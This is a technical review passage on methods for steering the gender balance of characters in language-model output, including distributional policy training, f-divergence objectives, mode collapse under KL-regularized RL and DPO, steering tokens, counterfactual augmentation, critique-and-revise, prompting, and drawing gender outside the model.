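p(x) = a(x) e^(λφ(x)) / Z

The factor e^λ multiplies the probability of every text about a woman, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the main experiment, 7.4% of the original model's biographies were about women. The odds were 0.074 to 0.926, so reaching even odds takes a factor of 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5. The weight λ is the natural logarithm of that factor, 2.53.

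After division by Z, which is 1.85, each text about a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before and each text about a man 0.54 times as likely. The divergence is ½ ln 6.8 + ½ ln 0.54, or about 0.65 nats. A model that wrote only about women would diverge by at least 2.6 nats.

With several overlapping features, such as gender and profession together, no such simple formula gives the weights. Khalifa and colleagues estimate them from samples. They draw 20,000 texts from the original model, count each text e^(λφ) times, and adjust λ until the weighted average is close enough to the target. For gender alone, the weighted share rises like this:

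| Weight λ | Each text about a woman counts as | Weighted share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 text | 7.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 texts | 18% |
| 2 | 7.4 texts | 37% |
| 2.53 | 12.5 texts | 50% |
| 3 | 20 texts | 62% |

### Training a second model to imitate the ideal

The formula can score a finished text but can't write one. A language model chooses one word at a time, and to follow the formula it would have to know at every word how each choice changes the chance that the text will turn out to be about a woman. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a copy of the original model to imitate the ideal one:

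1. Draw texts from a source model, which at the start is the original.
2. Weight each text by its score under the formula divided by its probability under the source model. At the start, a text about a woman gets a weight of 12.5 and a text about a man gets 1.
3. Adjust the copy so that each text becomes likelier in proportion to its weight.
4. If the copy is now closer to the ideal than the source model is, use the copy as the new source.

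Unlike a fixed reward, the weights change as training proceeds. Once 36% of the source's texts are about women, a typical text about a woman counts only about 1.8 times as much as one about a man. At 50% they count equally, so the weights no longer push the share of texts about women upwards.

### The biography experiments

The original model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, further trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. It wrote texts of 40 tokens, and a simple rule classified a text as female by the proportion of its pronouns that were female. The 7.4% share of women was well below the 18.6% that Khalifa and colleagues cite for English Wikipedia biographies. Part of that gap may come from the decoder, which left out the least likely words at each step, and part from the pronoun rule.

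Training raised the share of women to 35.6% according to the paper's text, or 36.7% according to its table. In four more runs, every biography also had to be about someone in a particular field.

| Field required | Share of women (target 50%) | Texts in the field before | Texts in the field after (target 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | | |
| Sports | 31.9% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art | 36.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
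| Business and politics | 37.7% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 28.8% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The model fell further short of 100% for fields that were rarer to begin with. This fits the theory, since restricting the model to sport requires a divergence of at least 1.7 nats and restricting it to science requires at least 4.4. Women were also rarest in the science run.

Another run set target shares for all four fields at once, but none for gender. Reducing the share of a common field was evidently easier than increasing the share of a rare one. Sport fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, both short of their 40% targets.

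The denominator of these shares probably includes texts that state no gender, since a text without any pronouns would count as one without female pronouns. Many 40-token biographies end before the first pronoun. If a quarter of the texts had no pronouns, 36% women overall would be 48% of the texts that state a gender, which is almost parity. The published results don't separate these texts, so they don't show how much of the shortfall is real.

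The texts themselves were rough. One sample introduces an American actress called Ashaun "Tom" Hicks and then refers to the same person as "he".

### Why the trained model fell short

One likely cause is a loose stopping rule. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ when the squared gap between the weighted average and the target fell below 0.01. With a single target, that allows a gap of almost 10 percentage points, so the search could have stopped with the "ideal" model at about 40% women. If it did, the trained model was only about 4 points short of the model it was imitating. Khalifa and colleagues discuss the shortfall as a problem of imitation and don't mention this possibility.

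Imitating such an ideal is hard. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, in general, no model that writes word by word can match it exactly. Khalifa and colleagues give an extreme example, a rule that accepts or rejects sentences by an arbitrary code computed from all their letters. A model could not predict halfway through a sentence whether the sentence would pass. Gender is much easier to predict, because a first name or a word like "actress" usually indicates it early.

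The difficulty wasn't specific to the researchers' algorithm; ordinary training on correct examples also fell short. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained the model on most of them, holding back the rest for testing. When the model best predicted the held-back texts, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised the figure, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

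A developer can close the remaining gap by discarding some of the output. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) describes a method that accepts each text with a probability based on how its score under the ideal compares with its probability under the trained model. In the simplest version, if 36% of the trained model's biographies are about women, a program would keep all of those and 56% of the biographies of men. This would balance the output and discard 28% of the texts. Applied to the original model, the same filter would discard about 85%. The toolkit *disco* (2023) includes this kind of sampling and extends the whole approach to models that respond to prompts, with a separate ideal for each prompt.

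### Other ways to measure the distance

The training objective was also part of the problem. KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Khalifa and colleagues minimised forward KL, which mainly penalises the trained model for missing texts that the ideal model makes likely. Reverse KL swaps the two models and mainly penalises writing texts that the ideal makes unlikely. Minimising either would give the same result if the trained model could match the ideal perfectly, but they favour different compromises when it can't.

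Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared four such measures in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average. One of their tests again used GPT-2 biographies and required 50% of them to have more female than male pronouns and all of them to contain a word from a science list. Reverse KL did best, though apparently with less varied texts, and forward KL did worst.

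Go and colleagues base their explanation on the size of the training signal. Forward KL gives enormous weight to any text that is much more likely under the ideal than under the trained model, so a few chance samples can dominate a batch. Reverse KL penalizes unlikely texts so heavily that the model may produce only a narrow set of safe ones. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes, and Go and colleagues recommend it as a default.

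Forward KL also lagged in a test where the trained model had the same architecture as the target and could in principle have matched it. Some of the 2020 shortfall therefore probably came from noisy training rather than from a limit on what GPT-2 could represent. On a separate task about positive sentiment, results improved steadily as GPT-2 models grew to 1.5 billion parameters, but the ranking of the four measures stayed roughly the same.

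### Why preference training collapses a distribution

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model, so that the text stays fluent. The best possible model under that objective has a familiar form:

p(x) ∝ a(x) e^(r(x)/β)

If the reward is 1 for texts about women and 0 for the rest, the result is the ideal model described earlier, with λ = 1/β. A reward can therefore produce parity if the penalty has the right strength. When 7.4% of the original model's texts are about women, β = 1 raises the share to 18%, β = 0.4 to about half and β = 0.1 to 99.9%. Dymetman derives formulas for calculating β from the desired rate.

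But the right β depends on the model's initial share of women for a given prompt. The same β that raises the share from 7.4% to 50% raises it from 40% to 89%. A developer who uses the same reward and penalty to train on many occupations will overshoot the chosen share for some and undershoot it for others.

In practice the penalty is often weak, so small differences in reward have very large effects. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain why in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The formula turns a difference in reward into a ratio of probabilities through an exponential. If β is 0.1 and raters slightly prefer one text to another, by 0.5 on the reward scale, the odds shift towards the preferred text by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the rewards are equal, the original model's skew is unchanged. Collapse onto a few texts is therefore the correct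 solution to the problem the developer has set, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which a penalty can counteract only if it is carefully tuned.

Dymetman adds a reason that applies to models too limited to match the ideal. In a toy example with five possible texts, three of them acceptable, one candidate model nearly matches the ideal mix but produces an unacceptable text 7% of the time. Another produces an unacceptable text only 2% of the time, but 88% of its output is a single text. If the penalty is weak enough, the second candidate scores better.

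Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write very positive text, using a reward with a KL penalty. The trained model wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, relies on the same formula. Suppose a developer wants 79% of the software developers a model mentions to be men, and builds pairs in which the man is preferred 79% of the time and the woman 21%. In DPO, these figures determine the strength of the preference, not the target share. The optimal solution multiplies the original odds of a man by (79/21)^(1/β), which for β = 0.1 is more than 500,000, so the share of men becomes practically 100%.

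### Choosing the gender before the answer

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by separating the choice of gender from the writing. Their model first produces a steering token, a single symbol that stands for one gender, and then an answer that should match it. Producing the chosen share then mainly requires setting the probability of one gender's token correctly.

Training combines two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. The calibration loss is the KL divergence between the target and the model's probabilities for the steering tokens. If t is the target share of women and q the probability of the female token, then:

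loss = t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

This is zero only when q equals t, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. For software developers in the US, t = 0.21, so the lowest point is at 21%, whereas the earlier straight line had its best value at one end.

The other loss is meant to make the answer match the token. It uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on answers labelled individually as desirable or undesirable instead of on compared pairs. The desirable example is a token followed by an answer of the same gender. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the undesirable example is the other gender's token followed by an answer of that other gender, so this token and answer also match. The training therefore includes no mismatch labelled as undesirable. The model seems to have learned the link anyway, since the share of male answers closely followed the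 probability of the male token.

The experiments covered 39 occupations, 25 from UK statistics and 14 from US statistics, and four models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion. Each model answered 100 differently worded prompts per occupation. In the main task, the models answered questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" rather than writing texts about people.

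Jiang and colleagues compared their method with four others: prompting the model with the desired shares, prompting it only to follow real-world statistics, DPO, and plain fine-tuning on example answers in the desired proportions. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the four models and counting only women and men.

| Method | UK labour statistics | UK parity | US labour statistics | US parity |
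|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.6 | 30.6 | 18.1 | 30.8 |
| Prompt stating the shares | 23.7 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| Prompt to follow real-world statistics | 31.9 | | 22.8 | |
| DPO | 18.3 | 50.0 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.9 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 6.7 |
| Steering token | 9.8 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

Prompting did not help on average, and it made the errors larger when the target was labour statistics. This may be because each run is a separate conversation. A model prompted to make 21% of its answers female has no record of its earlier answers, so it would have to choose at random with the right probability each time.

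The steering token outperformed plain fine-tuning only when the targets came from labour statistics. When the target was parity, the two methods did equally well, and both were within about 3 points of the error that chance alone produces with 100 answers. A developer who wants parity on a question like this one could therefore train on a balanced set of answers without the token. The token is worth adding when each occupation has its own target. For software developers, the target was 21% women, but women made up 8% of the uncorrected answers and 2% after plain fine-tuning.

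Removing parts of the method showed that the calibration loss matters most, at least in the two Qwen models tested. Without it, the larger model's error against UK parity rose from 5 points to 50. Using "he" and "she" as the symbols worked about as well as using the digits 0 and 1.

Under parity, DPO's error was exactly 50 points in all four models, which means that all the answers for each occupation had the same gender. Jiang and colleagues say this confirms that preference training converges on a single best response. The calculation above supports them when the target is labour statistics, where DPO made none of the software developers women. But it doesn't explain the parity result, because if half the pairs prefer a woman and half a man, the factor is 1 and DPO's best solution leaves the starting odds unchanged. Something in the training run must have shifted the odds, such as instability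 or an uneven order of examples. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the KTO loss with DPO inside their own method, the error under parity was 50 points in two of four cases and 10 and 26 in the others. This variation looks more like instability than a consistent tendency to converge on one response.

### New occupations and general ability

A model might memorise the shares for the occupations it trains on. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained on the UK occupations and tested on the US ones. The steering method's average error was about 9 points whether the target was labour statistics or parity. Plain fine-tuning had an average error of 15 points for labour statistics and 13 for parity. It did better than steering only for parity in the two Llama models.

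Parity should transfer easily to new occupations, because the target is always 50%. Matching labour statistics is harder, because the model has to estimate the share of women in an occupation it was never trained on. Oddly, three of the four models came closer to US labour statistics after training on UK occupations than after training on US ones. The models may already contain good enough information about the workforce, and only need training to reflect it in their output. Results may also vary by several points from one training run to the next, in which case some of the smaller differences between methods mean little.

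Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, also found transfer to new professions. They trained two Llama 3 models with a KL loss on sentences that pair a gendered word with a profession. On professions and sentence patterns not used in training, the average divergence from US labour statistics fell from 0.118 to 0.051 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.123 to 0.057 in the 3-billion-parameter model. But they measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made sentences and didn't count people in text it wrote. By their measure, both models were almost exactly at parity before any training, which is hard to reconcile with the unbalanced shares that other studies find in generated text.

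Neither method did much damage to the models' other abilities. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that their models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. After the steering training, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 81.4% to 81.1% on school mathematics problems and from 67.6% to 65.2% on following instructions. The general knowledge test is uninformative because the model scored about 27% both before and after training, and guessing would score 25%. Jiang and colleagues ran these tests only on the two Qwen models trained towards UK labour statistics.

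### No reliable correction in full stories

Jiang and colleagues also trained and tested the same models on short stories about a day in the life of someone with a given occupation. This is much closer to what people ask language models to write. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, read each story and labelled the character's gender. The errors, again averaged over the four models, barely moved:

| Method | UK labour statistics | UK parity | US labour statistics | US parity |
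|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.5 | 33.5 | 23.0 | 35.3 |
| Prompt stating the shares | 28.5 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 32.3 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 32.3 | 23.5 | 32.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.8 | 33.5 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| Steering token | 25.5 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 34.5 |

One method cut the error against US parity from 31 points to 7 for a direct question, but by less than one point for stories. Prompts telling the model to follow real-world statistics again had the largest errors, at around 40 points.

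Plain fine-tuning on stories in the right proportions left every average within about a point of where it started. DPO also changed little, although it had entirely eliminated one gender from the short answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as texts get longer. That may be true, but the results point at least as much to training that was too weak. All the trained methods used a very low learning rate and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A different method moved GPT-2's biographies from 7% women to about 36%, so the balance in longer text can be changed in principle, although at 40 tokens those biographies were still far shorter than a story.

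Weak training can't be the whole explanation either, because the steering token did change the mood of stories, though not the gender of their main characters. When the target was an even split between positive, negative and neutral stories, the steering method's average error was about 22 points, compared with 35 without correction. Plain fine-tuning again made almost no difference.

The labels could be part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that stories often leave gender implicit. If the labelling model then infers gender from occupation, it will label a plumber as male however well the training worked.

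A developer could compare each story's gender with the steering token that preceded it. If the tokens had the right shares but the stories didn't match them, the model needs stronger training to follow the tokens, or the developer could draw the gender outside the model and state it in plain words in the prompt. If the tokens themselves were skewed, the calibration failed.

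## Prompts, rewriting and balanced training data

A model trained on text in which most engineers are male can write mostly about male engineers too. One way to correct this is to balance the training text. Counterfactual data augmentation does this by copying each sentence and swapping the gendered words in the copy, using a list of pairs such as "he" and "she". For example, it adds "The engineer forgot her keys" alongside "The engineer forgot his keys", and the developer trains the model further on both.

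If the text has 900 sentences about male engineers and 100 about female ones, adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence gives 1,000 of each. The two sets are identical apart from the swapped words, so the method should also reduce differences in portrayal, which the ideal model of Khalifa and colleagues would preserve. Copying every sentence can produce only parity, but a variant that replaces some sentences with their swapped versions could produce other shares. In this example, swapping 14% of the sentences at random would raise the share of women from 10% to about 21%.

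The swapping program replaces words on a list without accounting for the meaning of the sentence, so it can turn "I saw her" into "I saw his" or produce a man who gives birth. It also misses any word that isn't on the list. Balanced training text doesn't guarantee balanced output either. The OLMo 7B model wrote about more women after fine-tuning on data that was 61% male.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address another weakness, which is that training on crudely swapped sentences makes a model worse at ordinary language. They add two steps before the training:

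1. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context.
2. The larger model produces several versions of each new sentence, and the researchers use the small model that needs correcting to score how uncertain the meaning is. They drop the 30% of sentences with the highest scores.

On the StereoSet test, GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 63.2% of cases before correction, 57.3% after ordinary swapping and 56.1% after swapping with context, where 50% means no preference. It preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one in 77.5%, 69.6% and 75.3% of cases, respectively. Adding context therefore mostly restored the preference for meaningful sentences that ordinary swapping had reduced. An older method that changes only the decoder did about as well on stereotypes (56.1%) and better on meaningful sentences (87.4%).

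These tests don't count the people in generated texts. The closest measure is the number of male and female words among the 20 most likely words from a fixed list of gendered ones. For GPT-2, the most common result was 7 male and 13 female words before correction, and 8 male and 12 female afterwards. Female words were already in the majority before correction, although Parihar and colleagues describe the change as less skew towards male words.

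### Control labels for dialogue

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) combined swapping with two other corrections. They used LIGHT, a collection of dialogues that crowd workers had written for a medieval fantasy game. LIGHT had 258 male characters, 159 female characters and 1,460 of no stated gender, and 73% of its gendered words were male.

In the first of the other corrections, workers swapped the genders of existing characters by hand, invented new characters and wrote 507 new dialogues, which added about 6% to the data. The instructions asked for diverse characters and gave examples such as a female adventurer. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones, so the researchers left out the new male characters.

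The other correction added a control label to each training example, showing whether the reply contained female words, male words, both or neither. The developer can then choose the label when the model is in use.

The table compares the trained models' replies with those people wrote at the same points in the dialogues. The first two columns of figures cover points where the human reply had no gendered words, and the last covers points where its only gendered words were female.

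| Correction | Gendered words, as a share of all words | Male share of gendered words | Male share where the human used only female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 88% | 78% |
| Swapped copies | 0.9% | 71% | 56% |
| New characters and dialogues | 2.8% | 82% | 72% |
| Control labels | 0.1% | 69% | 3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 64% | 7% |

The new dialogues had little effect by themselves, perhaps because there were so few. The control labels look best, but in this test the label came from the human reply, so the model had information about which kinds of gendered words to use. The result shows that the model follows the label, but someone still has to choose the label.

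When Dinan and colleagues gave every reply the label for both genders, male words made up 49% to 55% of the gendered words. However, about 9% of all words were gendered, compared with 2% to 4% without correction. The label for neither gender reduced that share to about 0.2%, and human judges found conversations with that label just as engaging as those with the uncorrected model.

*Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"* confirmed the main trends of the original study, although its uncorrected model was less male-leaning than the original. Both studies counted gendered words rather than people, so a queen who often mentions the king adds male words to the total.

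### Answers that the model revises

A model can also criticise and rewrite its answer before the user sees it. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, tested this with Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. The prompts asked for real people in 105 professions, for example "Can you name some CEOs?" The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt.
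2. It reads its answer, identifies ways in which the answer lacks diversity and suggests an improvement. It does this five times.
3. It reads all five critiques and rewrites the answer, producing five drafts.
4. It reads the drafts and votes for the one that is most diverse and best answers the question. The draft with the most votes becomes the final answer.

If the model also votes five times, this takes 16 generations instead of one.

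To measure diversity, Lahoti and colleagues looked up the people named in each answer in a database and calculated the shares p who were male, female or other. They then computed the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the genders

The first measure is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if half are women and half are men. Nine men and one woman score 0.47, as do nine women and one man. A second measure, the max-gap, is the difference between the largest and smallest of the gender categories' shares. Because "other" counts as a category, a list split evenly between women and men has a max-gap of 0.5, not 0.

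An answer that named nobody got an entropy of 0, and the uncorrected model named nobody about three-quarters of the time. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the average entropy by the share of answers that named someone.

| Method | Average gender entropy | Answers that named someone | Entropy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.02 | 26% | 0.08 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.03 | 24% | 0.13 |
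| Five example answers in the prompt | 0.25 | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constitutional AI, with examples | 0.23 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Critique and vote, no examples | 0.33 | 93% | 0.35 |
| Critique and vote, with examples | 0.49 | 96% | 0.51 |

Constitutional AI is an earlier method that uses one critique and one revision at a time. Critique and vote without examples beats it on average entropy, but not among the answers that named someone. With examples, critique and vote does best on both measures. Even then, its entropy was only 0.51, about the same as for lists with 11% women, so the answers were still far from parity. The max-gap fell only from 0.99 to 0.83.

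Human raters judged the answers from critique and vote without examples more diverse than the uncorrected ones in about 90% of ratings, and more helpful in slightly more than that. The uncorrected answers were easy to improve on because most of them named nobody. A more informative test used prompts for a specific group, such as female musicians. Critique and vote made the lists more ethnically varied while mostly keeping to women, whereas putting example answers in the prompt led the model to ignore the requested gender most often. Neither diversity measure accounts for whether the people named have the right profession.

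The method also works within a single answer, while distributional bias appears across many answers. A story with one main character has an entropy of 0 whether that character is a woman or a man. If the model critiqued each answer and replaced every male engineer with a woman, all its engineers would end up female. A reward for each female character would have the same effect.

*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) later used the same set of prompts but measured nationality, ethnicity and region rather than gender. *Proportionate Diversification of Top-k LLM Results using Database Queries* (2023) instead proposes taking each group's share from an outside database and prompting the model to match it.

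### Asking for balance

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues tested a plain instruction and a more elaborate one. They asked three models for stories about professionals in 25 occupational groups, with 24 stories per group in a single request.

In the first prompt, the researchers asked only that each character have a gender and an ethnicity. In the second, they asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both. For the third, they counted the characters in the first batch, showed the model the result and asked it to explain the skew. They then added its explanation to a prompt for balanced genders and ethnicities.

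The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | No correction | Plain instruction | Instruction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Total, out of 75 | 29 | 48 | 46 |

The explanations helped Claude but did worse than the plain instruction for the other two models. With GPT-4 Turbo, they did worse than no correction. The overall share of women had little room to improve, since it was 51.5% in all three models before correction. Dimgba and colleagues report larger gains for ethnicity, where the initial skew was greater.

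They also note that the explanations never contradicted the models' output. But each model had already seen the counts it was explaining, so this is weak evidence that the explanations correctly identify why the skew arose.

The uncorrected batches were more balanced than expected by chance. If each character were a woman with probability one half, independently of the others, only 16% of batches would have exactly 12 women, but 39% did. The models seem to balance a batch as they write it, since each new story follows the earlier ones in the same text. One drawback of batches is that the stories were only one to three sentences long, whereas the single stories in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* averaged 1,388 words.

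### Why separate conversations are harder

When a user asks for a single story, the model usually writes it in a new conversation, without access to the stories it has written for other people. It can therefore follow an instruction to balance gender only by choosing characters' genders at random, which models tend to do badly, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing its earlier answers helps a model. They asked eight models the same questions, on nine topics including gender, 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one continuous conversation. When they asked GPT-4o for a random choice among four options, its favourite option made up 77% of answers in separate conversations but only 29% in a continuous one, close to the ideal 25%. When they asked for its preference, the favourite fell only from 89% to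 68%.

The questions were multiple-choice and the averages cover all the topics, so they don't show how much a visible history would balance the characters in stories. But the results help explain why a batch of 24 stories can be balanced when separate requests are not, and why the prompts that Jiang and colleagues tested failed to produce the requested shares.

The word "balanced" is also ambiguous in a request for one story. The model might give the engineer a colleague of the other gender or avoid stating the engineer's gender, and neither would change the share of women among main characters whose gender is stated.

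Other details in a prompt can shift the gender share even if the prompt doesn't mention balance. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, adding one psychological attribute to the prompt significantly narrowed the gap between male and female cues for most models. But the effect depended on which gender people associate with the attribute, so adding attributes isn't a reliable way to reach a chosen share.

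### Drawing the gender outside the model

The application that sends prompts to the model can choose a character's gender at random and state it in the prompt, so that the model does not have to choose. Suppose a user asks for a story about a software developer and the target is 21% women. The application draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.21, the application asks the model for a story about a female developer. Otherwise, it asks for one about a male developer.

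In 1,000 stories, this gives 210 women on average, and between about 184 and 236 in 19 cases out of 20. To reduce this variation, a developer can shuffle 21 female and 79 male labels, use one per request and reshuffle after every 100. The developer can also include a small share of non-binary characters, whom models rarely write about unless prompted to.

The share then matches the target, provided that the model follows the prompt. Casula and colleagues found that models nearly always do so in English but often switch to masculine forms in Italian. If a model switched in half of the stories meant to be about women, a target of 50% women would yield only 25%.

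The application also needs a known target for each request, and it must not draw a gender when the request already determines it. A draw could produce a male nun, the kind of mistake found in Gemini's images. One safeguard would be a conditional instruction, such as "if the request leaves the main character's gender open, make her a woman". The model would then have to recognise the exceptions, and any it missed would cause errors in individual stories.

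Stating the gender may also bring in stereotypes. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, ChatGPT's stories were noticeably more generic when the prompt left gender open. Its stories about women included one with "a sea of gender-based obstacles", and 29 of its 40 non-binary characters were called Alex, Taylor or Jordan. Mickel and colleagues found similar gendered descriptions with prompts that didn't specify gender, so leaving it out doesn't avoid the problem. Using a name and a pronoun might work better than the phrase "a female engineer", which makes gender sound like the point of the story. However, a name can also suggest an age or ethnicity.

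Developers already use this method to create synthetic personas, profiles of invented people for research or training data. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes a system that takes gender from predefined tables to avoid the model's own defaults, and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) draws sex, age, race and state together from US census data. When developers leave gender to the model, the balance varies widely. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 generated more women than men, two Llama models generated more men than women, and 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary.

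Song and Hong (2026) ran the best test of the shares in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*. They examined a million invented Koreans. A statistical model set each persona's sex, age and region, and a language model wrote the description. The share of any group defined by those three attributes was within 1.81 percentage points of its share in the official population register for April 2026. It was within 0.56 points of the share in the 2024 census of Korean nationals, so the same personas can look more or less accurate depending on the reference. Song and Hong checked the recorded sex but not the descriptions, so their result doesn't show whether the two matched.

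No published study appears to have applied the random draw to ordinary story requests and compared it with the other corrections. Such a study would need to count the people in the finished stories and check how the stories describe them.

It would also need to include any filtering after the draw. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives women and men a 49% chance each, then uses a language model to discard combinations of attributes it classifies as implausible. If that model discarded a fifth of the female mechanics and none of the male ones, an even draw of mechanics would end up 44% female.
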